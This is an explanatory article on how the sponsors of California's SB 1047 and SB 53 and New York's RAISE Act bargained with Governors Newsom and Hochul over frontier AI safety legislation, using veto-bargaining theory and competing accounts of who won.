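# How sponsors of frontier AI bills bargained with Governors Newsom and Hochul

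## The bills, the governors and the rules of bargaining

Between 2024 and 2026, Democratic legislators in California and New York passed three bills on the safety of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. The bills defined these models mainly by the computing power or money used to train them. Democrats controlled the legislature and the governorship in both states, so each sponsor (the legislator who carries a bill) needed the signature of a governor of the same party. In California, Gavin Newsom vetoed the first bill and signed a narrower one a year later. In New York, Kathy Hochul signed a bill only after legislators had agreed to rewrite it. People who followed the negotiations disagree about how much the sponsors gained from them.

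Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, carried both California bills. SB 1047 (2024) would have put safety duties and legal liability on frontier developers. SB 53 (2025) mostly requires them to publish how they handle severe risks and to report serious incidents. Between the two bills, Newsom convened an expert panel, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models.

In New York, Assembly member Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, which covers safety plans and incident reports. BillTrack50's *NY S06953* (2025) lists 17 senators as sponsors or cosponsors, two of them Republicans. Hochul had been governor since 2021. Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs a Wave of Tech Legislation in NY* (2025) describes her as having long balanced policies that labor unions and other progressive groups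 support against those that industry wants.

| Date | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 7 February 2024 | Wiener introduces SB 1047 |
| 28 August 2024 | The Assembly passes SB 1047, and the Senate then approves the final text |
| 29 September 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 |
| 27 March 2025 | Gounardes introduces the RAISE Act in the New York Senate |
| 12 June 2025 | Both New York houses pass the RAISE Act |
| 12–13 September 2025 | Both California houses approve the final text of SB 53 |
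| 29 September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 |
| 9 December 2025 | The RAISE Act formally reaches Hochul |
| 19 December 2025 | Hochul signs it, with changes to follow |
| 27 March 2026 | Hochul signs the amendment that rewrites it |

### Leverage and baselines

A sponsor has leverage to the extent that they can get a law closer to their own bill than the one the governor would have chosen alone. Any claim about who won also needs a baseline outcome against which to measure gains and losses.

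*Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About "Chapter Amendments"*, by the New York open-government group Reinvent Albany, illustrates the difficulty with a hypothetical case. State law lets a donor give a candidate for governor up to $18,000, and the legislature passes a bill to lower the limit to $2,000. The governor dislikes the bill but thinks a veto would look bad, so she agrees to sign it if legislators set the limit at $12,000 instead. Under that deal, the sponsor has lowered the limit by $6,000 but given up $10,000 of the $16,000 cut that the legislature passed.

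The sponsor's leverage depends on what the governor wanted to begin with, so neither number measures it. The same $12,000 limit is a $6,000 concession from a governor who would happily have left it at $18,000, but no concession from one who privately thought $12,000 was about right.

There are three obvious baselines for judging the outcome of bargaining over the AI bills: no law, the bill as passed, and the governor's first offer. A sponsor who wants credit will tend to compare the outcome with no law or the first offer, while a disappointed supporter will tend to compare it with the bill as passed. They can therefore disagree about who won even if they agree on all the facts.

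### California: a fixed deadline

Both houses of the California legislature must approve the same text, so if the second house amends a bill, the first must vote on it again. *California Governor vetoes AI safety bill* (Bustamante, 2024) reports that Wiener substantially amended SB 1047 in mid-August, and that the bill went back to the Senate after the Assembly passed it on 28 August. The Assembly passed SB 53 on 12 September and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes the next day, according to the *Senate Daily Summary* (California State Senate, 2025). Once both houses agree, legislative staff check and print the final version and present it to the governor.

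From that point the governor has a fixed deadline. Article IV, section 10 of the state constitution normally gives him 12 days to sign or veto a bill. For the many bills that arrive at the end of the legislative year, he has until 30 September in even-numbered years and until 30 days after legislators leave for their recess in odd-numbered years. If he does nothing, the bill becomes law. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 one day before the 2024 deadline and signed SB 53 about two weeks before its deadline.

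A California governor also has to take the text as it stands. If he wants different wording, he needs to get it into the bill before the last vote, usually by having his staff talk to the sponsor. Otherwise he can sign the bill as written and then ask for a follow-up bill the next year, as Newsom did in 2023 with SB 253, another of Wiener's bills, on corporate climate disclosure.

A sponsor usually has more than one bill in front of the governor. In the same two days of September 2025, the California State Senate gave final approval to Wiener's bills on housing near transit stops and on Bay Area transit funding. A senator in that position and the governor both have some reason to stay on good terms.

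### New York: the governor picks the moment

New York's formal deadline is even shorter, at ten days, not counting Sundays (City & State, 2025). The ten days start only when the legislature formally delivers the bill, and in practice the governor asks for bills when she is ready for them. *Full list* (Clark, 2026) reports that Hochul acted on 61 bills "that she called up" about two weeks before, signing 40 and vetoing 21. She has 30 days to act on a bill left over into the new year, according to City & State (2024).

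So a sponsor can wait months for an answer. Plural Policy's *S 6953* (2025) shows that both houses passed the RAISE Act on 12 June and that the bill went to the governor 180 days later, on 9 December. Long waits are common. On 4 November 2026, 388 of the 759 bills passed that year were still waiting, according to NYPIRG's *With Election in Rear View Mirror, Governor Hochul Must Decide the Fate* (2026). Regular sessions end in June, so the governor's staff can spend the autumn negotiating with legislators who have gone home and cannot force a decision.

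Once she has the bill, the governor can sign it, veto it or let it become law without her signature. She can also negotiate a chapter amendment. This is a second bill that changes a newly signed law on terms the governor and legislators agreed before the signature. Reinvent Albany explains the usual sequence:

1. The governor's office asks for changes, sometimes because a state agency or a lobbyist has asked for them first.
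2. The governor, the Assembly speaker, the Senate majority leader, the sponsors and their staffs negotiate in private.
3. If they agree, the governor signs the original bill. She usually publishes a memo that describes the changes in general terms, though it can leave out specifics.
4. Legislators introduce the amendment as a new bill with a new number, and the public sees the wording for the first time.
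5. Both houses pass it and the governor signs it, mostly between January and March.

The changes can range from small edits to a complete replacement. The RAISE Act was, at least formally, completely replaced. New York State Senate's *S. 8828* repeals the whole article that the legislature had passed in June and puts a new one in its place. According to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026), the Senate passed the amendment on 28 January 2026, the Assembly passed it on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March.

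Until the governor signs the amendment, the original bill is the law. The RAISE Act as passed was due to take effect 90 days after it became law, which works out to 19 March 2026. The amendment moved that date to 1 January 2027, but Hochul signed it eight days after the original took effect, so the version she had refused to accept was in force on paper for about a week.

As far as Reinvent Albany knows, the agreement behind a chapter amendment is also only informal. In principle, legislators could get the governor's signature and then never pass the second bill. The group knew of no case where a chapter amendment had been stopped or vetoed, probably because legislators need the governor again almost at once. The agreed amendments come up in the same months as the state budget, in which "she holds the cards", according to New York Focus' *Here’s Every Bill That Kathy Hochul Vetoed in 2025*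 (2025).

### How often Hochul does this, and what people think of it

Hochul often vetoes bills or negotiates amendments to them. New York Focus counted 856 bills passed by the legislature in 2025. She vetoed 140 and negotiated amendments to another 88, blocking or changing 27 percent of the total. The outlet calls this more aggressive than any of her recent predecessors. In 2024 she vetoed fewer bills and negotiated amendments to more. A 2024 analysis cited in a Rockland County Business Journal column found that she amended about one bill in seven, roughly twice her predecessor's rate.

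Earlier governors varied in how often they made these deals. City & State's *How chapter amendments are helping Gov. Kathy Hochul keep legislators happy* (2021) counted approval messages, the memos that announce them. Andrew Cuomo issued fewer than 40 in six of his ten full years. George Pataki issued more than 100 in his first three years but only 13 in his last five combined.

The RAISE Act was therefore one of dozens of negotiations. WAMC's *New rules for NY prisons, artificial intelligence as Gov. Hochul signs stack* describes several from the same weeks. State senator Julia Salazar had passed a bill to enlarge the commission that oversees prisons from three members to six. Hochul agreed to two extra members, both part-time. Salazar said she was disappointed but also called the law "a really serious step". Her two reactions illustrate the baseline problem, since the law added fewer members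 than her bill but left the commission larger than before.

Critics object to the secrecy and to how far the changes can go. Reinvent Albany accepts that chapter amendments can quickly repair drafting errors and unworkable requirements, but says they can also gut a bill. It says governors like them because a veto of a major bill makes headlines, while a complicated amendment mostly doesn't. Assembly member Ra called the process "one of the least transparent things we do" in January 2025, according to Citizen Portal's *Assembly passes multiple 'rules report' bills after floor criticism of chapter amendment* (2025), a machine-written summary of the debate. Ra then voted for the amendment, as did everyone else who voted. The Rockland County Business Journal column argues that chapter amendments keep the original bill's core goal and change only how it is carried out. That is plainly true of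 some chapter amendments but hard to defend as a general rule, since nothing in the procedure limits what the governor can ask for.

Legislators who have bargained with governors describe having to decide whether to accept changes or risk a veto. Governors don't always threaten a veto explicitly, City & State reported in 2021, but one is always possible. "Sometimes you got to swallow it," said state senator Diane Savino, recalling a deal to exempt New York City's public housing authority from a bill on mold. Legislators sometimes hold out when they suspect a bluff, and Assembly member Linda Rosenthal thought a governor would not want to veto bills that protect vulnerable people or animals. The changes governors seek don't always weaken a bill. Hochul wanted one bill to require mortgage companies to inform borrowers within 30 days rather than 60, and the sponsor was glad to agree.

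### Overrides

In both states, a two-thirds vote of each house can override a veto. That requires 54 of 80 Assembly members and 27 of 40 senators in California, and 100 of 150 Assembly members and 42 of 63 senators in New York.

SB 1047 passed with too few votes to override a veto. Bustamante gives the final votes as 48 to 16 in the Assembly, six short of the override threshold, and 30 to 9 in the Senate, three above it. Opposition in the Senate had grown since May, when it first passed the bill by 32 to 1. SB 53 got 29 votes to 8 on its final passage through the Senate, two more than an override would need, but Newsom signed the bill, so no override was needed.

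The RAISE Act passed the Senate almost unanimously, as Andrews reported in *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*, and received roughly 120 votes in the Assembly. If everyone who voted for the bill had also been willing to vote against Hochul, the legislature could have overridden a veto.

The legislatures almost certainly would not have overridden vetoes of the AI bills. Cozen O'Connor's *New York Note* (2025) judged overrides unlikely that year because Democrats no longer had a supermajority in the Senate and would have needed Republican help. Custom matters more than the vote count, though. New York Focus calls an override "unheard of in Albany", and about 60 of the bills Hochul vetoed in 2025 had passed unanimously, including one that would have set deadlines for agencies to answer public-records requests. California's legislature last overrode a governor around 1980,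 during Jerry Brown's first stint in office. Legislators take little risk in voting for a popular bill when the governor has the last word, but voting to override would humiliate the head of their own party.

A lopsided vote can still make a veto embarrassing, but Hochul vetoed 60-odd unanimously passed bills in one year, which suggests that she can tolerate a fair amount of embarrassment.

### A model of veto bargaining

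Political scientists usually start from a 1978 article by Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal, *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*. In their model, an official proposes a level of public spending, and voters can only accept it or reject it in favor of a fixed fallback level. Voters will accept any proposal they like at least as much as the fallback, so an official who wants a big budget proposes the biggest one they will accept. The worse the fallback is for the voters, the more the official can get. The same reasoning works with a legislature in place of the official, a governor in place of the voters, and existing law as the fallback.

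In this illustration, the possible laws lie on a line from 0 (no law) to 10 (the sponsor's ideal). The governor's ideal is 4, and the sponsor and the governor each care only about how far the law is from their own ideal. The numbers do not measure any of the three bills.

With no law, the governor is 4 points away from his ideal, so he will sign anything up to 8, which is also 4 points away. A sponsor who moves first and knows this will pass a bill at 8, or just below 8 to break the tie, and the governor will sign it. The sponsor's leverage is 4 points, the distance between the law and what the governor would have picked alone. In general, the most a sponsor can get is twice the governor's ideal, up to the maximum of 10. A governor at 2 would sign nothing above 4, while a governor at 5 would sign the sponsor's whole bill.

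But sponsors have to guess where the governor is. Suppose this sponsor guesses 5 and passes a bill at 10. The governor is really at 4, so the bill is 6 points away from him, while having no law is only 4 points away. He vetoes the bill. Charles Cameron's *Veto Bargaining* (2000), a book about American presidents and Congress, covers what happens when the legislature can try again. The sponsor now knows that the governor is not at 5 and comes back with a bill at 8 if the new guess is 4, or at 6 if the sponsor overcorrects and guesses 3.

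A governor whose position is at 4 would much rather have a bill at 6 than one at 8. So he has a reason to veto even a bill he could accept, in order to seem tougher than he is and get a better one next time. The drawback is a year or more without any law.

If the governor makes the last offer and the sponsor can only accept or reject it, the governor offers 4, the law he wants. The sponsor accepts because it prefers any law on the line to no law. The sponsor therefore has zero leverage, even though it can truthfully claim a gain of 4 compared with having no law.

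Chapter amendments put New York's governor close to this position, but if the sponsors reject her terms, she must still sign or veto the original bill. Suppose the legislature passed a bill at 7. That bill is 3 points from her ideal, while no law is 4 points away, so her veto threat is a bluff. Sponsors who realize this can reject her terms and keep the 7. A bill passed at 9 is 5 points from her ideal, which makes her threat credible. The sponsors then do better to accept her ideal of 4, so in this setup the more ambitious bill produces the weaker law.

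The political damage from signing or vetoing a bill shifts these limits. If vetoing a popular bill hurts the governor as much as one extra point of distance, the most she will sign rises from 8 to 9. If signing it would do her the same amount of harm with donors or employers, the limit falls from 8 to 7. In the weeks before a signature, lobbyists and backing groups (the outside organisations that formally promote a bill) spend much of their effort trying to change how much a veto or a signature would hurt her.

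*The Power of American Governors* (2012), by Thad Kousser and Justin Phillips, applies bargaining theory to the states. Its subtitle, *Winning on Budgets and Losing on Policy*, summarizes the main result. A state must have a budget, and a governor can usually withstand a long standoff better than legislators can, especially part-time legislators with other jobs. But nobody has to pass a governor's policy proposals, so legislators who dislike them can let them die. The roles were reversed with the AI bills, because legislators wanted a new law and the rules in both states allowed the governor to let it die.

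The hard part of applying this to Newsom and Hochul is identifying each governor's ideal. It is private, and a governor who is still negotiating has good reason to misstate it. It also may not be a single number, because a frontier AI bill has fines, deadlines, definitions and a list of companies it covers. A governor might be at 2 on the fines and 7 on the reporting deadline.

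## Three accounts of who had the upper hand

Participants and close observers give three accounts of these negotiations. Critics say the governors dictated the terms and the sponsors accepted what was left. The sponsors and their allies say they turned a veto in California and a rewrite in New York into binding laws that neither governor had proposed. The governors and their defenders say the bills got better because the governors asked for evidence, flexibility and one standard across states. Some people have given more than one of these accounts at different times.

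### "The governors dictated the terms"

The critics' best evidence comes from New York. In December 2025 Hochul sent legislators a redline, a marked-up text showing the cuts and additions she wanted. Citing two people who had reviewed it, Lapowsky reported in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* that Hochul had crossed out the entire bill and replaced it with California's SB 53, almost word for word. One source summed up her message as "Take it or leave it", and one saw little difference between "signing this bill and a veto".

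The comparison with a veto sounds like hyperbole, but there is an argument behind it. SB 53 already applied to the large developers, so a New York copy would have given them almost nothing new to do. The main change, Lapowsky notes, would have been that New York's attorney general could punish violations too. The sponsors could have announced a new law, and the gain over having no New York law would still have been close to zero. (A second copy would be worth more if California ever repealed or weakened the first.)

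The sponsors said much the same before the outcome was decided. Gounardes wrote on X that New York could lead on AI safety or "cave to the pressure of the same Big Tech and VC bullies" who wanted to block state AI laws, according to Fox News' *Dem state lawmakers blame Big Tech pressure*. Bores, who was running for Congress, said the industry's attack ads against him were also "a message to the governor".

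Some observers kept to this view after the deal. City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports gains for both sides in its headline, but describes the result as essentially a rewrite based on California's law. Berman and Oberfield, lawyers at Bond, Schoeneck & King, concluded more bluntly in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (2025) that the New York law goes no further in substance than SB 53. They wrote four days after the signature, when the public could not yet read the amendment.

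In California, the critics can point to the veto. Gary Marcus, a scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, said in KQED's *California Blinks* (2024) that SB 1047 was already "watered down" when it reached Newsom and that its remaining value was mostly symbolic. Wiener had removed a planned oversight division and the attorney general's power to sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe happened. Marcus thought tech companies would conclude from the veto that they could "cause enormous chaos" and probably never have to repair the damage.

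Marcus's complaint is only partly about Newsom. Wiener says he changed the bill in response to constructive criticism from companies, academics and others, and that the governor's office did not engage with him while the bill was in the legislature. If that is right, Wiener made his concessions to people who could not sign the bill, and Newsom then vetoed it.

Other critics blame the industry's hold on Newsom. *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, includes a statement from Teri Olle, who directs Economic Security California Action, one of the groups that backed the bill. She said the bill's failure showed the "enduring power and influence of the deep pocketed tech industry". Lorena Gonzalez, who leads the California Labor Federation, called Newsom "enamored" with tech, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to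 stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024).

Consumer Watchdog's *Newsom Touts Regulating Tech While Vetoing Bills Actually Regulating It* tries to show a pattern in Newsom's vetoes. TechNet, a trade group whose members include Meta, Apple, Google and Amazon, had opposed SB 1047 and four other bills he vetoed that season, on subjects such as children's data and driverless trucks. This is weak evidence on its own, because a list of vetoes leaves out the bills that the industry opposed and Newsom signed. One such bill that year limited "addictive feeds" for minors, and two tech trade groups had fought it, according to the Los Angeles Times.

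Critics mostly use the bill as passed as their baseline, though Marcus uses the bill as introduced. By either baseline, the sponsors in both states lost a lot. The strongest evidence against this account is that Hochul's "take it or leave it" offer was not final, which suggests she could not dictate every term. Her redline gave developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, such as the theft of a model or loss of control over it. The version she agreed to gives them 72 hours, as City & State New York reported.

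The New York sponsors' own praise for SB 53 also makes it harder to argue that it was a poor law in the first place. On the day Newsom signed it, they called it "groundbreaking" and "so effective" in the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes and AM Bores* (2025). Ten weeks later, someone close to the talks compared nearly the same text to a veto. The two views are compatible, since a law can be useful when it first passes and redundant when nearly the same text is passed again.

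### "The sponsors won laws that nobody had offered them"

Shortly after the veto, Wiener told an interviewer that SB 1047's failure would be "a win in the long run" if it led to "actual, tangible policy" (*Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort*, 2024). His formal statement was angrier, calling the veto a setback and saying that companies' voluntary safety commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public."

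A year later California had an enforceable law, SB 53, which Senator Scott Wiener's office described as turning the companies' voluntary commitments into legal requirements. Sunny Gandhi of the youth-led group Encode, who had called the 2024 veto disappointing, called SB 53 "a notable win" (Lima-Strong, 2025, *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*). Sacha Haworth of the advocacy group Tech Oversight California called it "a key victory" for people trying to hold tech executives accountable.

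*Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), a press release from the governor's office, also quotes Wiener thanking Newsom for convening the working group, "working with us to refine the legislation", and signing the bill. A senator's thanks in a governor's press release are normally very weak evidence, especially when the senator will need the governor to sign future bills. The remark about refining the bill is more informative, because Wiener had complained in 2024 that he would have welcomed the governor's input "during the legislative process when there was time to make changes". By his own account, then, he got to negotiate with Newsom in 2025 as he had wanted to the year before.

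In New York the sponsors claimed victory at once. Gounardes told City & State he thought it was "credible to say" that they had passed what was "now the strongest law in the country". Bores said they had "proved that SB 53 is not the ceiling on AI safety", contrary to claims by some in the industry. He added in Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) that they had "defeated last-ditch attempts from AI oligarchs to wipe out this bill".

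Bores's point about the ceiling has merit, even if he is also taking credit. If New York had copied SB 53 exactly, two of the biggest tech states would have had the same law, and companies could have treated it as the most any state should ask. By going even slightly further, New York showed legislators elsewhere that they could add something too. New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025) lists the additions the sponsors claimed over California, including the shorter reporting deadline, higher fines for repeat violations, and an office funded by fees on developers.

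The same men had been warning of surrender about a week earlier. The terms improved in between, but they also had more reason to sound pleased. Before the deal, they wanted to make a weak law embarrassing for Hochul. Afterwards it was their law as well, and Bores had a congressional primary to win. In February 2026, he described it to constituents in *3rd Annual State of the District* (Bores, 2026) as the country's "most comprehensive" law on AI transparency and safety, and assured them it was "tightly scoped" to the largest systems.

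Bores was franker in May 2026, in New York Editorial Board's *Alex Bores on Housing, AI Regulation, and His Campaign for Congress* (2026). Asked whether the RAISE Act was good enough, he said it didn't go far enough. He called it the strongest AI safety law in the country and said he was "embarrassed by that fact on behalf of the country". He said Hochul's redlines "did significantly water down the bill", and that the final law was weaker than the bill the legislature had passed, which was weaker than his earlier drafts. Bores therefore accepts most of the critics' facts, but he reaches a different verdict because he compares the law with those of other states.

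He had also said in advance that he would prefer a weaker law to none. "[T]he optimal version is one that exists," he told Transformer in October 2025 for its article *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. He was comparing a state law with a federal one that Congress had not passed, but the same attitude applies to bargaining with a governor.

The sponsors judge the outcome in California against having no law, and the outcome in New York against Hochul's first offer. These comparisons make the sponsors look most successful, but both are reasonable, because California did end up with no law in 2024 and Hochul did propose the redline.

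The strongest evidence that the sponsors lacked the upper hand is how much of the final text came from the governors' side. The New York law is mostly the California text that Hochul had proposed, with changes. In California, according to Lima-Strong, Wiener's office revised SB 53 to "more closely align" with the report of Newsom's working group. Newsom may therefore have signed roughly the law he would have chosen himself. If he did, Wiener got a real law but showed little leverage in getting it. Wiener's best reply is that Newsom announced the group on the day he vetoed SB 1047, and might never have convened it if that bill hadn't reached his desk.

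### "The governors improved the bills"

The governors' defenders reject the idea that a weaker bill is a worse one. Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat from San Jose and her party's senior member on the House science committee, made the most detailed case. In a letter to Wiener, Lofgren (2024) said she supported AI rules that address demonstrable risks, but that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy". She had several specific objections to SB 1047:

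- It tied developers' liability to industry and federal guidance that did not exist yet.
- It concentrated on hypothetical catastrophes and largely ignored present harms such as discrimination and nonconsensual deepfakes.
- It would have made the original developer liable for other people's misuse of a model. She expected developers to respond by no longer releasing open models, which anyone can download and adapt.
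- It required a way to shut models down. She thought nobody would build a product on a model that its developer could switch off at any time.

Lofgren supported the bill's whistleblower protections and CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster for researchers and startups, both of which are in SB 53. Eight California Democrats in Congress wrote to Newsom about the bill on 15 August 2024 (Lofgren and Eshoo, 2024). After the veto, Lofgren commended Newsom and repeated that AI rules should rest on "empirical data" (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto*, 2024). Wiener said leading AI researchers had helped to craft the bill. He found any suggestion that it lacked an empirical basis insulting and called it "patently absurd".

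Newsom described the process as a search for balance. In September 2024 he said he wanted to keep California's "dominance" in technology but felt a deep responsibility to address the more extreme concerns about AI. A year later, Newsom (2025) wrote in *SB 53 Signing Message* that his experts' report had given the state "a roadmap to regulate frontier AI prudently and proactively". He also asked legislators to keep the law aligned with any future federal standard that was at least as protective.

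The reactions to SB 53 give this account some support. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, had warned that SB 1047's limits on open models would be a "death knell" for academic AI, according to CalChamber (2024), published by California's chamber of commerce. She then helped lead Newsom's working group and endorsed SB 53. Anthropic, which had given SB 1047 only cautious support, became the first major developer to endorse the new bill, and Meta called it "a positive step", as KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* reports. But companies would also be expected to warm to a bill that asked less of them. The KQED headline reflects this less charitable view.

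Hochul argued for clarity and uniformity. In her approval message, which Berman and Oberfield quote, she objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes one of the clarifications, which allows a developer to describe the limits of what it knows about an incident if an unrelated third party has modified the model. In public, Hochul stressed that New York and California now had "a unified benchmark" while the federal government lagged. Her spokesperson Kristin Devoe had already said that New York's approach "should be a model for the nation", according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025).

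Parts of the industry welcomed the alignment with California. Tech:NYC (2025), which represents New York's tech companies, praised it for reducing "patchwork policy". *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* (Andrews) reports that OpenAI's Chris Lehane still preferred a federal standard but called the combination of the two states "a big step in the right direction".

Like the critics' account, this one compares the outcome with the bill as passed, but it treats most of the changes as improvements. It therefore partly addresses whether the changes were good rather than who had the upper hand. Hochul could have been right about every definition she changed and still have overpowered the sponsors. The account can, however, explain why a governor might want a narrower bill even if no lobbyist asked for one.

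The 72-hour deadline is the most embarrassing fact here too. Hochul's approval message lists it among the requirements the agreement added, but the legislature's bill already had one, and her redline would have replaced it with California's 15 days. She presented as an improvement something the sponsors had won back from her, and it makes the two states' laws less uniform.

Newsom's defenders have a smaller problem of the same kind. If Newsom wanted to improve SB 1047, he could have said so before its final vote, but Wiener says he didn't. Newsom also called it one of those rare bills where "it depends on who the last person on the call was", which fits poorly with a careful weighing of evidence.

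### Opponents of any state law

Unlike the governors, some companies and trade groups that disliked the original bills did not want states to regulate the development of frontier models at all, so SB 53 was a defeat for them.

The trade groups CCIA and Chamber of Progress urged Newsom to veto California's frontier AI bill. Collin McCune of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz said the bill contained some thoughtful provisions but "misses an important mark by regulating how the technology is developed". He said the federal government should lead. In New York, NetChoice and Chamber of Progress asked Hochul to veto the RAISE Act. Chamber of Progress told her the bill lacked "a clear policy rationale", according to Transformer.

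Leading the Future, a political fundraising group backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, says it wants a national framework in place of a patchwork of state laws. Bores doesn't believe this. He says the group opposes "any standard whatsoever" and would support him if it wanted a national framework, since one is part of his platform. A copy of an NBC News report, *The candidate at the center of the brewing midterm AI war*, quotes both sides. It also quotes the group's strategist, Josh Vlasto, as saying of the negotiations that the original RAISE Act "was ultimately rejected". On that point, the group agrees with the people who accuse Hochul of giving in to it.

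Lofgren also thought the subject belonged at the federal level, but she wanted rules once the evidence could support them, and she said in 2024 that Congress was working on the issue. Congress had still not passed a comparable law when the governors signed theirs. Both governors cited the lack of a federal law as a reason for their states to act, so they disagree with the industry groups that object to state action itself.

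### Where the accounts disagree

The accounts disagree partly about what the laws contain. Gounardes calls New York's the strongest in the country, while Berman and Oberfield say it goes no further in substance than California's. Both could be nearly right if New York's law is only slightly stronger. Much depends on whether the changes the sponsors won would make a developer behave differently. A new office that can write rules might matter much more than stricter wording in the description of a safety plan.

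The accounts also disagree about motives. One of Lapowsky's sources had a "gut reaction" that Leading the Future had scared Hochul. Devoe replied that donations have no effect on government decisions. Neither statement proves anything. Lapowsky's sources also said that the redline went further than Tech:NYC had wanted, and that the group preferred some of the RAISE Act's language to California's. That doesn't fit the idea that Hochul simply did what the local industry asked, though she could have been responding to pressure from national groups or just preferred to copy California.

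In Newsom's case, the political scientist Thad Kousser suggested to KQED that officials who couldn't judge the technical arguments may have seen a veto as the safer choice. He also thought a politician of Newsom's stature would consider how people would judge him years later. Either concern could have led to a veto without any deference to donors. Todd O'Boyle of Chamber of Progress gave an economic reason in the Los Angeles Times: tech is a major employer in California and helps pay for its social programs.

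Finally, the accounts differ on how much outside events helped either side. President Trump signed an order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. Bores says the sponsors defeated that attempt to stop the bill. The order may equally have helped them by letting Hochul present signing the bill as standing up to Trump.

California's SB 53 probably made it easier for Hochul to sign a frontier AI bill, but it also gave her a milder text to sign. Insiders told Transformer in October 2025 that she was unlikely to veto the RAISE Act, especially since California now had a law, but they worried that she would weaken the bill. If they were right about the veto, the sponsors were never likely to end up with no law, so they had less to fear from "take it or leave it" than the phrase suggests.

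## Newsom's veto of SB 1047

Wiener published an outline of SB 1047 in September 2023, introduced the bill in February 2024, and spent most of a year negotiating over it with companies, researchers and investors. He said he never got to negotiate with Newsom.

The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to publish a safety and security protocol (a plan for preventing catastrophes), test each model for the ability to cause critical harm, and take reasonable care to prevent such harm. Critical harm meant, roughly, mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. Developers would also have had to undergo outside audits and be able to shut down any copy of a model they still controlled.

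### Concessions to companies and critics

Wiener told KQED that he had personally met some of the bill's loudest opponents, including Andreessen Horowitz, several Stanford professors and the large tech companies. Startup founders also grilled him in July 2024 at an event held by Y Combinator, a startup incubator, where Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, appeared unexpectedly and attacked the bill, according to *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort*.

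The most detailed offer came from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. On 23 July, it told Buffy Wicks, the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, that it opposed the bill as written but would support it if legislators made a long list of changes (Anthropic, 2024). It mainly objected to "pre-harm enforcement", which would have let the state sue a developer over an inadequate safety plan even if nothing had gone wrong. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew what a good plan looked like. It wanted companies to write their own plans and share liability if a bad one contributed to a catastrophe.

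Wiener accepted much of this on 15 August. Calvin lists the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the groups backing the bill. The table compares them with Anthropic's main requests.

| Anthropic's request | What Wiener did |
|---|---|
| Abolish the planned Frontier Model Division | Abolished it, but gave three of its tasks to an existing state agency |
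| Sharply limit enforcement before any harm | Limited civil penalties to actual harm or imminent risk, but let the attorney general seek court orders earlier |
| Make the quality of a developer's protocol a factor in judging reasonable care | Agreed |
| Remove references to perjury | Agreed |
| Remove rules on uniform pricing of computing power | Agreed |
| Exempt people who spend less than $10 million, or 10 percent of a model's original cost if that is more, on modifying it | Exempted those who spend less than $10 million |
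| Remove the duty of cloud companies to check their customers' identities | Kept the duty |
| Allow 15 days rather than 72 hours to report a safety incident | Kept 72 hours |

Some of the amendments made the bill stricter. They required developers to publish their protocols and audit reports, which the earlier text had them send only to the state, and required the state agency to write binding rules for auditors. Wiener said he had accepted "a number of very reasonable amendments" but not everything Anthropic wanted, according to TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*.

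In return, Anthropic (2024) sent Newsom a lukewarm letter on 21 August. The company said the bill was now about halfway between the original and Anthropic's own version, and that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it wasn't certain. It also blamed the bill's supporters for some of the opposition, saying they had given too little attention to unnecessary burdens until very late.

Most other opponents did not change their position. Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI called the amendments "more about optics than substance" in the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). Lofgren and Eshoo wrote to the Assembly speaker, Robert Rivas, that Wiener had made "great improvements", especially the public reporting, but still asked the legislature to reject the bill. The concessions may still have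 helped in the Assembly. Christian Grose, a political scientist at the University of Southern California, thought some of them made the bill more likely to pass.

### No terms from the governor

Wiener told KQED (*Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom's Desk as 'Ill-Informed'*) that he made the changes largely to improve the bill's chances with lawmakers and the governor, given the state's huge budget deficit. Pluribus News pointed out that dropping the new division would likely make the bill cheaper. In a sense Wiener was bargaining with Newsom, but he had to guess what Newsom wanted. One guess was a bill that cost the state less, though the veto message never mentions the state budget.

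Newsom's office has offered little to rebut Wiener's claim that it did not engage. In August 2024 his spokesperson Izzy Gardon told the Los Angeles Times that the office does not typically comment on pending legislation, and that Newsom would evaluate the bill "on its merits should it reach his desk". That statement doesn't rule out private talks, but Newsom has cited such talks when they helped his case. In his veto message on a driverless truck bill, released the day before he vetoed SB 1047, he said he had offered several amendments without success, according to the Los Angeles Times. His message on SB 1047 mentions no offers.

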